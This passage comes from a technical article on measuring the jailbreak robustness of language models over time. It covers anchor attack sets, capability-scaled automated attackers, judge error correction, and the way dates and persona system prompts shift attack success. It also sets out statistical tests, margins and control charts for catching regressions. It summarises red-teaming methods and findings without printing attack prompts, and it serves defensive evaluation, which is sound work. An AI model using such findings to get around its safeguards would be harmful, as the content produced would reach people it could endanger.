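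A new release built on the same base as its predecessor will probably share many of its weaknesses, and an anchor set of attacks collected on the predecessor should expose them. A release with a new architecture may do well on the same anchor set merely because the attacks were fitted to the old one. Testers can reduce this problem by collecting the anchor set from several unrelated models.

The choice of harmful requests needs similar care, because the testers will have to keep using them. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one of the 160 supposedly harmful requests in an earlier study of jailbreaks asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model answered it. A release that answers such questions more often will have a higher ASR, though few people would call it less robust.

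The anchor set should also include attacks that failed, because the attack success rate on a set of only past successes starts at 100% and can only go down.

Finally, the old model has to be available when the new attacks are ready, and it may not be. MLCommons selected ten systems but tested only eight, because the hosting service changed its catalogue shortly after the selection. Testers who rely on a hosted model should run the new attacks on it before the provider retires it. After that, they can still compare the two releases on the old attacks, but they can't tell how much of the rise from 10% to 18% was due to the new attacks.

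### When the attacker is a language model

In many automated tests, one language model writes attack prompts, reads the target's replies and tries again. Using the same attacker model every year removes one source of variation, but it also introduces a bias, because target models tend to become more capable with each release, and a more capable target is harder for the same attacker to fool.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, using more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. The attackers were 22 open-weight models, stripped of the safety training that would have made them refuse. The 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The attackers used four automated methods to try to get answers to 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request, and a judge that took no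 part in the attacks scored the replies. The study measured capability by score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

More capable attackers succeeded more often, and the ASR fell steeply once the target's score passed the attacker's. The researchers fitted a curve for each target. If a is the attacker's score and t the target's, both written as fractions, and logit(x) means ln[x / (1 − x)], the curve is

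logit(ASR) = k × [logit(a) − logit(t)] + b

The constant k describes how quickly the attack success rate (ASR) changes with the capability gap between attacker and target, and b describes how well the target resists an attacker of equal capability. The median values were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79.

With these values, a tester can estimate the bias. An attacker that scores 60% on the test would succeed on about 31% of requests against a target with the same score, but on only about 12% against a target that scores 75%. So if a developer's model improved from 60% to 75% between releases and b stayed the same, a tester who kept using the same attacker would see the ASR fall by more than half. An attacker that had improved by the same amount as the model would still succeed on about 31% of requests.

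The bias can hide a regression. Suppose the new release also has weaker safeguards, so that an equally capable attacker would succeed on 45% of requests instead of 31%. The old attacker would succeed on only about 20%, so the published ASR would still fall.

The lower figure correctly shows that the new model resists the old attacker better, but that threat is going out of date because real attackers can switch to newer models too. The same applies to human testers whose skills don't improve. Panfilov and colleagues treat a person as an attacker with a fixed score of 89.8% and forecast that human testers will succeed less often as models overtake them. This forecast is an extrapolation, and people may learn new tricks that the four automated methods don't reproduce.

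The curve works better as a warning than as a correction factor. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their test scores would predict, which suggests that heavy safety training can outweigh capability. A general knowledge test also measures attacking skill only indirectly, so a weak model trained specifically to attack may do better than its score suggests.

Testers can treat a new attacker model like a new set of attacks and run both the old and new attackers on both releases. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever someone releases a substantially stronger open model, even if the systems haven't changed.

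Many automated attackers use a helper model to rate each attempt and guide the next one. In tests with two fixed attackers, changing the helper hardly affected the attack success rate (ASR) when all 25 attempts counted. When only the helper's top-ranked prompt counted, the ASR rose with the helper's capability. Upgrading the helper between tests could therefore raise the one-attempt ASR while barely changing the 25-attempt ASR.

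### Keeping the judge steady

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a successful jailbreak. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the criteria in seven well-known studies. Some counted a reply as a success if it contained no refusal phrases or if it answered the question directly, while others looked at how harmful it was or whether it broke the policies of Meta or OpenAI. The scoring methods also differed, and included keyword lists, trained classifiers and language models. If a tester changes the criterion or scoring method between two dates, the results are not comparable unless the old figures are recalculated, as they were in the Gemma study when its success criterion changed.

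Stored replies can largely restore comparability when the judge changes. Testers who have kept every reply can score the old ones with the new judge and the new ones with the old judge. Together with the original scores, this gives four figures, from which testers can separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the model. Rescoring is cheap, and it works even after a provider has withdrawn the old model.

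Rescoring old replies with a new judge doesn't always make results comparable. In an adaptive attack, the judge often guides the search, so a different judge would have led the attacker to different prompts, and no replies to those prompts exist. If testers stopped at the first success, a stricter judge may reject it, and there are no later attempts to score. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their own paper because existing logs weren't enough, and they warn that testers often can't correct a flawed comparison afterwards without very detailed logs.

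It helps to store the ratings behind each verdict as well as the verdict itself. The MLCommons judge gives most replies two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how far the reply treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. Separate rules turn the ratings into a verdict, and for most kinds of harm a 2 on either counts as a violation. If the rules change, testers can apply the old rules to the new ratings without anyone rereading the replies.

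Since even an unchanged judge can make different mistakes on different versions, it needs checking against human labels. Testers can then correct for its mistakes by rearranging the formula for the expected ASR to give the true success rate α:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a judge correctly flags 90% of successful attacks on both versions (its TPR), but wrongly flags 5% of failed attacks on the old version and 10% on the new one (its FPR). If 10% of attacks truly succeed on each version, the measured ASR will rise from 13.5% to 18%. The formula corrects both figures to 10%, but only if the testers have estimated the judge's error rates separately for each version.

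MLCommons researchers compared a judge's verdicts with human labels on 859 replies. Nine people labelled the first 40. They agreed well on the final verdict (reliability 0.88) but less well on the two ratings behind it, acceptability (0.54) and practical help (0.63). One person labelled the rest. Measured against these labels, the judge passed 16.4% of unsafe replies as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe replies as unsafe. Maple and colleagues chose a judge that more often errs by flagging safe replies because they consider it more dangerous to miss an unsafe one.

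These error rates can't be applied directly to the benchmark's results. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe replies would give a perfectly safe system an unsafe-response rate of 37.9%, but the rate across all systems under attack was only 18.65%, so the formula would produce a negative success rate. The judge evidently flagged a much smaller share of safe replies on the benchmark than in the labelled set, perhaps because the labelled replies were harder to judge.

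Labelled samples need to resemble the replies that the judge will score, so some should come from every new version and every new family of attack. MLCommons' sample contained no examples of two attacks added to the benchmark later. Maple and colleagues noticed that the labels seemed to vary more with the system that wrote the reply than with the person who labelled it, so they recommend drawing future samples from more systems.

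A judge with a high published accuracy needs the same checks. JailMeter, built by Huang and colleagues, strips a reply down to the passages that answer the harmful question before judging it. Its verdicts matched human labels on 97.27% of 330 replies. But all the replies came from GPT-4o mini, the researchers left out any that contained a standard refusal phrase, and only complete answers counted as successes. JailMeter might be less accurate on replies from another model or under a looser criterion.

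If the judge is a hosted language model, its provider may also change it between two dates. Testers can check for this by giving the judge the same stored replies each time. If its verdicts differ more between dates than between two runs on the same day, the judge has probably changed. Testers should then rescore the earlier replies before comparing results.

### Repeated replies

A difference in the number of replies per request can make a comparison invalid even within a single paper. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported an ASR of 89% for one attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for another. The first figure was based on the most harmful-looking of 392 replies to each request, while the second was based on a single reply, so the two figures don't show which attack is better.

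Temperature can affect results when testers count the best of several replies, even if it barely changes the results for single replies. In experiments on Llama 2, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the attack success rate for a single reply stayed at about 20% at all but the highest temperatures. With 49 replies per request, the share of requests broken at least once rose with the temperature. Higher temperatures gave more requests a small chance of success instead of practically none, and many of those succeeded at least once in 49 tries. If a provider raised the default temperature between two test dates, a tester who used 49 replies would report a decline in robustness that might not appear in single-reply tests.

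Angell and colleagues handle variation between replies by generating ten replies to each attack prompt and recording the mean and highest of the judge's scores. The mean shows how reliably the prompt works, and the highest score shows whether it ever works. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't always make replies repeatable. Angell and colleagues cite earlier work in which two GPT-4 snapshots still gave varying replies at that setting.

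### The date in the system prompt

Some settings, such as the date in the system prompt, can change without anyone editing them. Many open models come with a chat template, which is code that wraps the user's message in standard text, and some templates add today's date to the system prompt. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, tested the effect on six open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. They kept everything else fixed and made the models give the same output whenever the input was the same. Changing the date from one plausible value to another between 2024 and 2026 switched a median of 6.6% of answers on ordinary benchmarks between right and wrong. Moving it by one day switched 4.3%. Most of the switches cancelled out, so overall accuracy typically changed by only about 2 points.

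The effect on stored attacks was larger. Zahran and colleagues took 786 jailbreak prompts that had succeeded against Llama-3.2-3B with the date set to 26 April 2026. All of them succeeded again with the same date. At each of eight other plausible dates, chosen at random, between 15% and 32% failed. Only 2.5% failed at all eight, so most of the prompts that failed at one date still worked at another.

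With an anchor set made up of those 786 successes, the model would have appeared to improve at all eight dates, although it had not changed. Some of the prompts were borderline cases that happened to work on the day the researchers collected them. Other borderline prompts presumably failed that day and would have worked on a different one, but the experiment did not include them, so it doesn't show that the ASR over all attacks depends this strongly on the date. In a separate test with harmless requests that looked unsafe, no plausible date changed any model's refusal rate by a statistically significant amount.

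Testers can easily hold the date constant when they run a model on their own machine. When Zahran and colleagues did this and kept the rest of the setup the same, their reruns were identical to the last character. But none of the eleven widely used evaluation packages and leaderboards they examined fixes the date by default. With a hosted model, the provider may add a date on its own servers, where the tester cannot see or control it. Testing the old and new models on the same day removes some of the uncertainty, though that day's date may still affect the two models differently.

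### The rest of the system prompt

Other text in the system prompt can have a much stronger effect. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared attacks on seven open-weight models in their default setup, then sent the same attacks again with a personality description as the system prompt. They wrote five descriptions, one for each Big Five personality trait, and none was meant to affect safety. They used three attack methods and 50 harmful requests, and set the temperature to 0 to avoid random variation.

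One attack's success rate (ASR) against Llama-2-7B was 2% in the default setup and 58% with the description of a conscientious character. A different attack's ASR against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 2% with one of the descriptions. At least one description raised the ASR in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. When the researchers sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak, none succeeded under any description, so a test with plain requests would not have shown the effect.

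The effect of a character description depended on the attack. The conscientious character raised Llama-2-7B's attack success rate (ASR) by 56 percentage points under one attack, by 4 under another and not at all under the third. The wording also mattered. Llama-2-13B had an ASR of 14% in the default setup and 6% with the original description of an agreeable character, but it averaged 18.4% across ten paraphrases of that description. A developer who rewrote a system prompt for style could therefore change the result from an apparent improvement in robustness to an apparent decline.

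The seven models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. With only 50 requests, each request counts for 2 percentage points. The effect may be smaller in current commercial systems, but it is large enough here that testers should keep the exact text of the system prompt fixed when comparing results over time.

A single fixed prompt is a narrow basis for judging a model that people use in many different ways, though. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B looked almost equally weak under one attack in the default setup, with ASRs of 88% and 90%. With the five personalities, the first ranged from 72% to 84% and the second from 38% to 86%. Park and colleagues summarise this spread in a State Sensitivity Indicator:

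SSI = 1 − 2 × the standard deviation of the ASR across setups

The ASR is written as a fraction here, and an indicator value near 1 means that the setup makes little difference. Llama-3-8B scores 0.88 and Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.62. Vicuna scores 0.98 even though it failed on at least 94% of requests in every setup, so the indicator needs to be read alongside the ASR. Testers can apply the same idea by tracking the ASR separately for each of a small, fixed group of system prompts, including the one their product uses.

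### What to record at each measurement

Testers tend to record the settings they chose and overlook the ones that software chose for them. Zahran and colleagues checked 16 published papers that used models whose templates insert the current date. Thirteen papers named the graphics processor and ten gave the temperature or its equivalent, but none gave the date in the prompt. A record that allows a later comparison should include:

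- the exact model identifier or a copy of the weights, the hosting service, and any filters known to run around the model
- the day of the test, and the date that appeared in the prompt
- the full text that the model received, including the system prompt and whatever the template added
- the temperature and other sampling settings, the limit on reply length, the software version and the reasoning mode, which made a difference of more than 40 points for one model in Cisco's tests
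- the version of the attack set, the models on which the testers developed it, and any attacker model and helper
- the number of attempts per request, the rule for stopping, and the way in which the testers combined the results
- the judge's version and instructions, the success criterion, and the judge's verdicts on the human-labelled sample
- every reply, including errors and empty ones, with a separate verdict for each attempt.

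For a hosted model, some of these entries will be unknown. Marking them "unknown" is better than leaving them blank, because a later reader might take a blank to mean "unchanged".

Much of this can stay private. MLCommons publishes its scoring rules and the judge's error rates but withholds the attack prompts, the code and the judge's configuration. Authorised auditors and researchers can access these, along with the replies and the human labels, to check a disputed result without making the attacks public.

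## Choosing a baseline and an alarm threshold

Once measurements from different dates are comparable, testers have to choose a baseline and a margin. The baseline is the earlier measurement or fixed standard that they compare new results with. The margin is the largest decline from the baseline that they accept without acting.

### Four possible baselines

Developers usually compare a new model with the previous release, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an article by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. This is the comparison that matters to a customer who is deciding whether to upgrade. The old model is also likely to be available still, so testers can run new attacks on both. The weakness of this baseline is that small declines add up. Suppose a developer allows the attack success rate (ASR) of each release to be up to 2 percentage points higher than that of the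 last:

| Release | ASR | Previous release plus 2 points | Original release plus 2 points | Fixed ceiling of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | – | – | Pass |
| 1 | 7% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | 9% | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 3 | 11% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 4 | 13% | Pass | Fail | Fail |

All four releases pass the developer's own test, but by the end attacks succeed 2.6 times as often as they did at the start.

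Medical researchers call this problem biocreep. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard for testing the next one. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, recommends basing margins at least partly on the original drug's results against a placebo. For model releases, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, suggest comparing every release with a fixed reference or keeping a cumulative budget for losses. Under a budget of 4 points, a developer that lost 3 points in one release would have 1 point left for all later ones.

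Comparing new models with a fixed early release catches the decline at release 2. After a few years, though, that release may be so weak that every new model beats it easily, which is not much reassurance. Its provider may also have withdrawn it.

Comparing each model with the best release so far is stricter, because every improvement raises the standard for later releases. But the best score is partly luck. If four releases all have a true ASR of 10% and testers measure each on 200 requests, the lowest of the four results will average about 7.8%. A fifth release with the same true ASR would look about 2 points worse than the best. Testers can reduce this bias by rerunning the best release alongside the new one instead of relying on the stored score. They should also check that the best release was usable, because the most jailbreak-resistant GPT-3.5 snapshot often ignored the prompt's answer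 format.

An absolute standard, such as a ceiling of 10%, doesn't depend on a developer's history, so it can't drift as releases get worse. On its own it detects decline poorly, because a model could go from 1% to 9% and still pass. A developer can use several baselines at once without many extra runs. Comparing a model with the previous release helps locate the change that caused a decline, while a fixed release or a ceiling helps catch a gradual decline over many releases.

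### An absolute floor: FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards

In July 2026, FAR.AI published the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, an absolute standard for resistance to jailbreaks that seek help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Security Leaderboard* that the Standard is based on 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 strengthen the attack, 17 disguise the content and 6 are follow-up messages. Software combines them into complete attacks. To meet the Standard, a model must have reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily found combination can reliably get usable help from it.

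FAR.AI tested each model with 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester had put together. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the 72 harmful requests in any one domain. It ran the full set of requests only for attacks that had done well on small samples.

The Standard is deliberately a minimum. Attacks that other developers already defend against can break a model that fails it, but a model that meets it may still be insecure, partly because Version 1.0 leaves out adaptive attacks. FAR.AI plans to raise the Standard over time, and anyone tracking a model across that change will need to keep running Version 1.0 as well.

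The 75% cut-off also makes the Standard a coarse measure of change, because an attack's success rate could rise from 10% to 70% without the attack counting as universal. A record of passes and failures would also show no change between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, two releases of a SpaceXAI model, because both fall short of the Standard. Yet the expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had a similar or larger number.

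The automated judge's errors probably make the counts too low. In a check against human labels, the judge missed 23.6% of successful attacks and counted 2.3% of failed ones as successes. If those rates applied to every jailbreak, a jailbreak would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to score above the 75% cut-off. The rates evidently vary between jailbreaks, because FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks in biology, where the judge missed 33% of successes. At that rate, even an attack that always worked would score below the cut-off on average.

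### How much an unchanged model varies

Before setting a threshold, testers need to know how much the attack success rate (ASR) varies when the model stays the same. They can measure this by retesting the same model with new random seeds, on different days, through the service that its customers use.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) ran null tests, which compare two samples from the same model. Each of 40 model configurations was tested twice on questions about whether a model would seek more power or resources than its task required. The two scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. For 2 of the 40 configurations, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero, which is what chance would produce. Scores for one unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers. A 3-point alarm would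 go off often on this test even if the model had not changed. The questions were not jailbreaks, so testers should measure how much scores vary on their own attacks.

Suppose five reruns of an unchanged model give ASRs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. If the testers knew this figure exactly, they could expect 95% of differences to be within about 4 points. Because they have estimated it from only five runs, they should allow about 6 points.

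Reruns on the same requests reveal only part of the uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Prediction variance comes from the model giving different replies to the same request. Testers can see it by rerunning the same requests. Data variance comes from the choice of requests. A different set of 200 equally suitable requests would have given a different ASR, but rerunning the original 200 can't show how different. Testers can estimate data variance from the spread of results between requests.

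Retraining also adds variation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared models trained with the same recipe. The vulnerability of one model to each prompt correlated with that of another at about 0.85 for one source of prompts and 0.77 for another. A developer that repeats its training without intending any change may therefore introduce new weaknesses. Customers are exposed to these weaknesses, so an alarm about them is valid. But the developer can't attribute the decline to a change in its recipe until it has compared several training runs with each recipe.

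### Small rates and repeated attempts

The usual 95% confidence interval for a rate p measured on n requests is p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]. It works badly when few attacks succeed. If none do, it has zero width, as though the testers had proved that the model can't fail. The Wilson interval, which FAR.AI uses, avoids this:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 10 successes in 200 requests, the Wilson interval runs from 2.7% to 9.0%. For no successes in 1,000, it runs from 0% to 0.4%. FAR.AI found no successes against several models when it tried 1,000 random combinations of techniques. There are more than 100 million possible combinations, so if 0.4% of them worked, there would still be some 400,000 universal jailbreaks.

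An exact test is also safer than the usual approximations when counts are small. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that an open-weight Llama model gave no unsafe responses to 75 harmful requests in English and 35 unsafe responses to 375 requests in five other languages. If the true rates were equal, the probability of seeing no unsafe responses in English would be 0.0013 by Fisher's exact test. This figure is only approximate because the test treats the requests as independent, and the 375 appear to be the same 75 requests translated into five languages.

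Repeated attempts on one request cause the same difficulty. If a request is easy to break, most attempts on it will succeed, so ten attempts carry less information than ten different requests would. If the correlation between attempts on one request is ρ, then n requests with K attempts each are worth about

nK / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

independent attempts. With 100 requests, ten attempts on each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 attempts are worth only about 180. Related questions can have a similar effect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one that ignored the grouping.

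A common solution is to resample whole requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) used templates and translations to turn each original request into many versions. It then randomly resampled the original requests 2,000 times, keeping all versions of a request together, and used the spread of the recalculated results as the confidence interval.

### Testing the same requests on both versions

Testing both versions on the same requests removes much of the noise caused by some requests being harder than others. Suppose attacks succeed on 25 of 500 requests with the old version and 40 of the same 500 with the new one, so the attack success rate rises from 5% to 8%. If testers treat the results as two separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from just below zero to 6.1 percentage points, so they can't rule out chance.

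The paired results contain more information. Say that 18 requests break on both versions, 22 are newly broken and 7 are newly resisted. If the versions were equally robust, the 29 changed outcomes should split about evenly between the two directions. A split as uneven as 22 to 7 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. This comparison is called McNemar's test. With b and r as the shares of requests newly broken and newly resisted, the standard error of the change is

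√[(b + r − (b − r)²) / n]

which gives an interval from 0.9 to 5.1 points.

Averaging several attempts per request makes a paired comparison even more precise. Wang estimates that on a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging. Extra attempts eventually stop helping because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of requests.

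### How many requests a test needs

Testers can calculate in advance how many requests they need. For two separate samples with true success rates p₁ and p₂, the number per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which raises a false alarm 5% of the time if nothing has changed. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the stated size. For a rise from 5% to 8%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009, or about 1,055 independent requests per version.

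| Rise in ASR | Requests per version |
|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 430 |
| 5% to 8% | 1,055 |
| 5% to 7% | 2,200 |
| 5% to 6% | 8,100 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |

Pairing can reduce the number of requests testers need. Wang found that on many capability tests, the variance of the paired difference was about the same as the variance of one model's score. If that also holds for attacks, pairing would cut the number of requests roughly in half.

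Many safety tests are much smaller than this. With 200 requests per version and no pairing, testers would have about a 13% chance of detecting the rise from 5% to 7% at the first release in the earlier example. They would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise only when comparing the original with release 4, whose rate is 13%.

The smallest change that a test detects with 80% power is about 2.8 standard errors. Kaplan calculated that his set of 35 harmful requests could detect only changes of 11 to 23 points, depending on the model and its settings. A report of "no significant change" should include the smallest change the test could reliably detect, so that readers know how large a decline the test could have missed.

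### Testing many categories at once

Testers who split results by category get more chances to see a decline that isn't there. If they test ten independent categories at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so with ten categories, testers flag a category only if its p-value is at most 0.05/10, or 0.5%. Holm's method gives the same protection and is slightly more sensitive. Testers put the p-values in order, compare the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stop at the first one that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged categories below a chosen level, here 5%. Testers find the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/10, and flag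 the k categories with the smallest p-values.

Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.003, 0.006, 0.012 and 0.018, and the rest are above 0.04. Bonferroni and Holm each flag one category, while Benjamini–Hochberg flags four. The longer list is more useful if the only consequence is a larger retest, and the stricter methods suit an alarm with serious consequences. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies either Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg to every comparison, not just the ones someone chooses to report. Repeating one test every month creates a similar problem and needs its own methods.

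### Making the developer show that a release is safe enough

Every correction for false alarms makes real declines easier to miss. This is a serious problem if a developer releases every version that no test has shown to be worse, because a small, noisy test is the easiest to pass. A non-inferiority test instead requires the developer to show that any worsening stays within a preset margin.

Let d be the measured rise in ASR, SE its standard error and m the margin. At the one-sided 5% level, the two rules are:

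- **No detected harm:** release unless d − 1.645 × SE is above m.
- **Non-inferiority:** release only if d + 1.645 × SE is below m.

Suppose the ASR rises from 5% to 6% on 200 requests per version, and the margin is 2 points. The true rise could plausibly be from −2.8 to 4.8 points. The developer can release the model under the no-detected-harm rule but not under the non-inferiority rule, because 4.8 is above 2. With 5,000 requests per version and the same rates, the upper limit would be about 1.8 points and the model would pass the non-inferiority rule.

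Zhang and colleagues compared the rules in simulations with 32 categories, one of which had worsened by more than its margin. With 512 examples per category, the no-detected-harm rule released the harmful model in 99.7% of trials and an exact non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%. The simulated model exceeded its margin by only a tenth, so most of these releases would have done little extra damage. But the rule can also miss larger declines. They calculated that when a model's score falls by 0.20, with a margin of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.10, the no-detected-harm rule releases it 56% of the time and the non-inferiority rule less than 0.1% of the time.

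The non-inferiority rule also needs no correction for multiple testing when every category has to pass. If one category is beyond its margin, the model can be released only if that category passes by mistake, which has at most a 5% chance however many other categories there are. But requiring every category to pass makes good models fail more often. Suppose a new version is exactly as robust as its predecessor, with an ASR of 5%. By the usual approximation, an 80% chance of passing one test with a 2-point margin requires about 1,500 requests per version. An 80% chance of passing in all ten categories requires about 3,200 requests per version in each category, if the categories are independent. Pairing reduces both numbers.

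Few developers have test sets that large. In an experiment with programs that read handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues had 35 to 37 examples per digit and a margin of 3 points. Every candidate failed, including some with a higher average accuracy than the existing model. They recommend keeping the existing model when this happens, which is safe only if that model still resists current attacks. Their evidence is mostly synthetic, and they do not claim that developers can certify language models this way at a realistic cost.

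A non-inferiority test can also pass a bad model if the attacks are too weak. *Through the looking glass*, an article on medical trials, points out that a trial may appear to show non-inferiority even if it can't tell an effective therapy from an ineffective one. Similarly, an old attack set that breaks neither version of a model would make the new version look non-inferior. Testers can check for this by including a model known to be less robust and confirming that it fails. Kaplan included such a control by fine-tuning a model on harmful medical advice. The altered model complied with 38% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 13% for the original.

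### Setting the margin

A margin can be absolute, such as 2 percentage points, or proportional, such as a 25% increase. A 25% increase allows another 10 points when the ASR is 40%, while a 2-point margin allows an ASR of 0.5% to grow fivefold. Using the narrower limit avoids both problems, but checking a proportional limit on a very low rate takes many requests. For example, detecting a rise from 0.5% to 0.75% takes about 15,600 requests per version without pairing.

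According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, drug regulators' guidelines call for two limits on how much worse a new drug can be than an existing one, and researchers must use the narrower. One typically preserves at least half of the existing drug's effect, and the other is the smallest difference that matters clinically. Preserving half of the effect would be far too lenient for most safeguards. If safeguards cut the ASR from 60% to 5%, it would permit an ASR of 32.5%. The margin should therefore depend on how much extra harm people will accept.

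That amount differs between harms, so a single margin for every category makes little sense. A margin of zero may seem right for the most severe ones, but a model exactly as robust as its predecessor would then pass a non-inferiority test only about 5% of the time. A small positive margin combined with an absolute ceiling is more workable. A developer might adopt rules like these:

| Requests | Warning: run a larger test | Blocking: keep the old model |
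|---|---|---|
| Severe harms, such as weapons | Any measured rise in ASR | Fails to show that the rise is below 0.5 points, or has a confirmed universal jailbreak |
| Other harms | A measured rise of more than 1 point | Fails to show that the rise is below 2 points |

The warning level can rely on the measured change alone, because a false alarm leads only to another test. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes this kind of alarm for medical systems, which goes off when a score falls more than a fixed amount below its baseline. The measured change alone is too weak a basis for deciding a release. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a rule that used only the measured change released the harmful model about 41% of the time. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for testing new versions of text classifiers, also separates the two levels. In a pilot, it flagged 16 regressions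 and treated 11 of them as serious enough to block a release.

People who are not under pressure to ship the model should set the margin before anyone sees the results. Wide margins are tempting because they make tests smaller and cheaper, and someone who already knows that the ASR rose by 2.5 points can find reasons to accept a margin of 3 points.

Developers should also choose the candidate model before the final test. When Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 harmful candidates and released any that passed a test with no correction for multiple candidates, at least one harmful model passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% significance level by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. A developer that repairs a failed model and retests it needs new test requests or a plan for repeated testing made in advance.

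### When rules call for a new assessment

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers providers of the most advanced models a way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, providers must carry out a full risk assessment immediately before releasing a model. They compare each risk with preset tiers, quantify a safety margin that allows for gaps in their tests and ways around their safeguards, and apply preset criteria for acceptable risk.

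The Code has lighter requirements for some models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer". For example, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that their providers may not have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports. A provider that relied on similar capability scores to claim this status could miss a decline in robustness, so the comparison should also test how both models respond to attacks. Comparing each new model with the same fixed model, one that has been through the full process, would also prevent a chain of slightly weaker models from qualifying one after another.

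Researchers have proposed more specific triggers for retesting. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests whenever the model version, the prompt templates or the method of ranking retrieved documents changes, and after major updates to the documents. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* calls for a full safety re-evaluation after architectural changes, such as adding image input.

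Neither kind of rule specifies how large a decline is acceptable. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective or to compare them across models. Until there is one, developers will mostly choose their own margins. Publishing each margin before the test would let outsiders see whether it later changed.

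## Detecting a decline from repeated measurements

Some teams test the same model repeatedly, because a provider might change it without notice or because they want to check every internal build. Suppose a team makes 200 attack attempts a week with the same attacks, judge and settings, and the attack success rate (ASR) is normally 5%. The team wants to detect a rise to 8% quickly, without investigating a false alarm every few weeks.

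Most methods for detecting a decline from repeated measurements come from manufacturing, where factories have had this problem for about a century. *NIST/SEMATECH Engineering Statistics Handbook Chapter 6* (Prins, 2003) describes statistical process control as comparing a process's current performance with its past performance to make sure it has not got worse.

### Why weekly significance tests raise false alarms

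If the team runs an ordinary test at the 5% level every week on new data and the model never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. On average, a false alarm comes every 20 weeks.

If a team pools all its results so far and tests the total each week, false alarms build up more slowly because the weekly results are closely related. But a team that never stops testing will still eventually get a false alarm.

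Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, simulated a model whose true quality stayed at 90%. A t-test compared the first 40 measurements, the baseline, with a moving window of later ones. Without correction for repeated testing, it raised a false alarm in about 80% of simulated histories.

For a year of weekly tests, the Bonferroni correction would set the significance level of each test at about 0.1%, which keeps false alarms rare but makes the tests much less sensitive. Each test also uses only that week's results, so five slightly bad weeks in a row provide no more evidence of a decline than one.

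### Control charts and weighted averages

A control chart plots each result against time, with a line at the normal level and limits on either side. IEEE's *Control charts* traces the method to Walter Shewhart at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s and puts the usual limits three standard deviations above and below the average. With 200 attempts and a normal ASR of 5%, one standard deviation is about 1.54 percentage points, so the upper limit is 9.6%. The team would raise an alarm in any week with 20 or more successful attacks.

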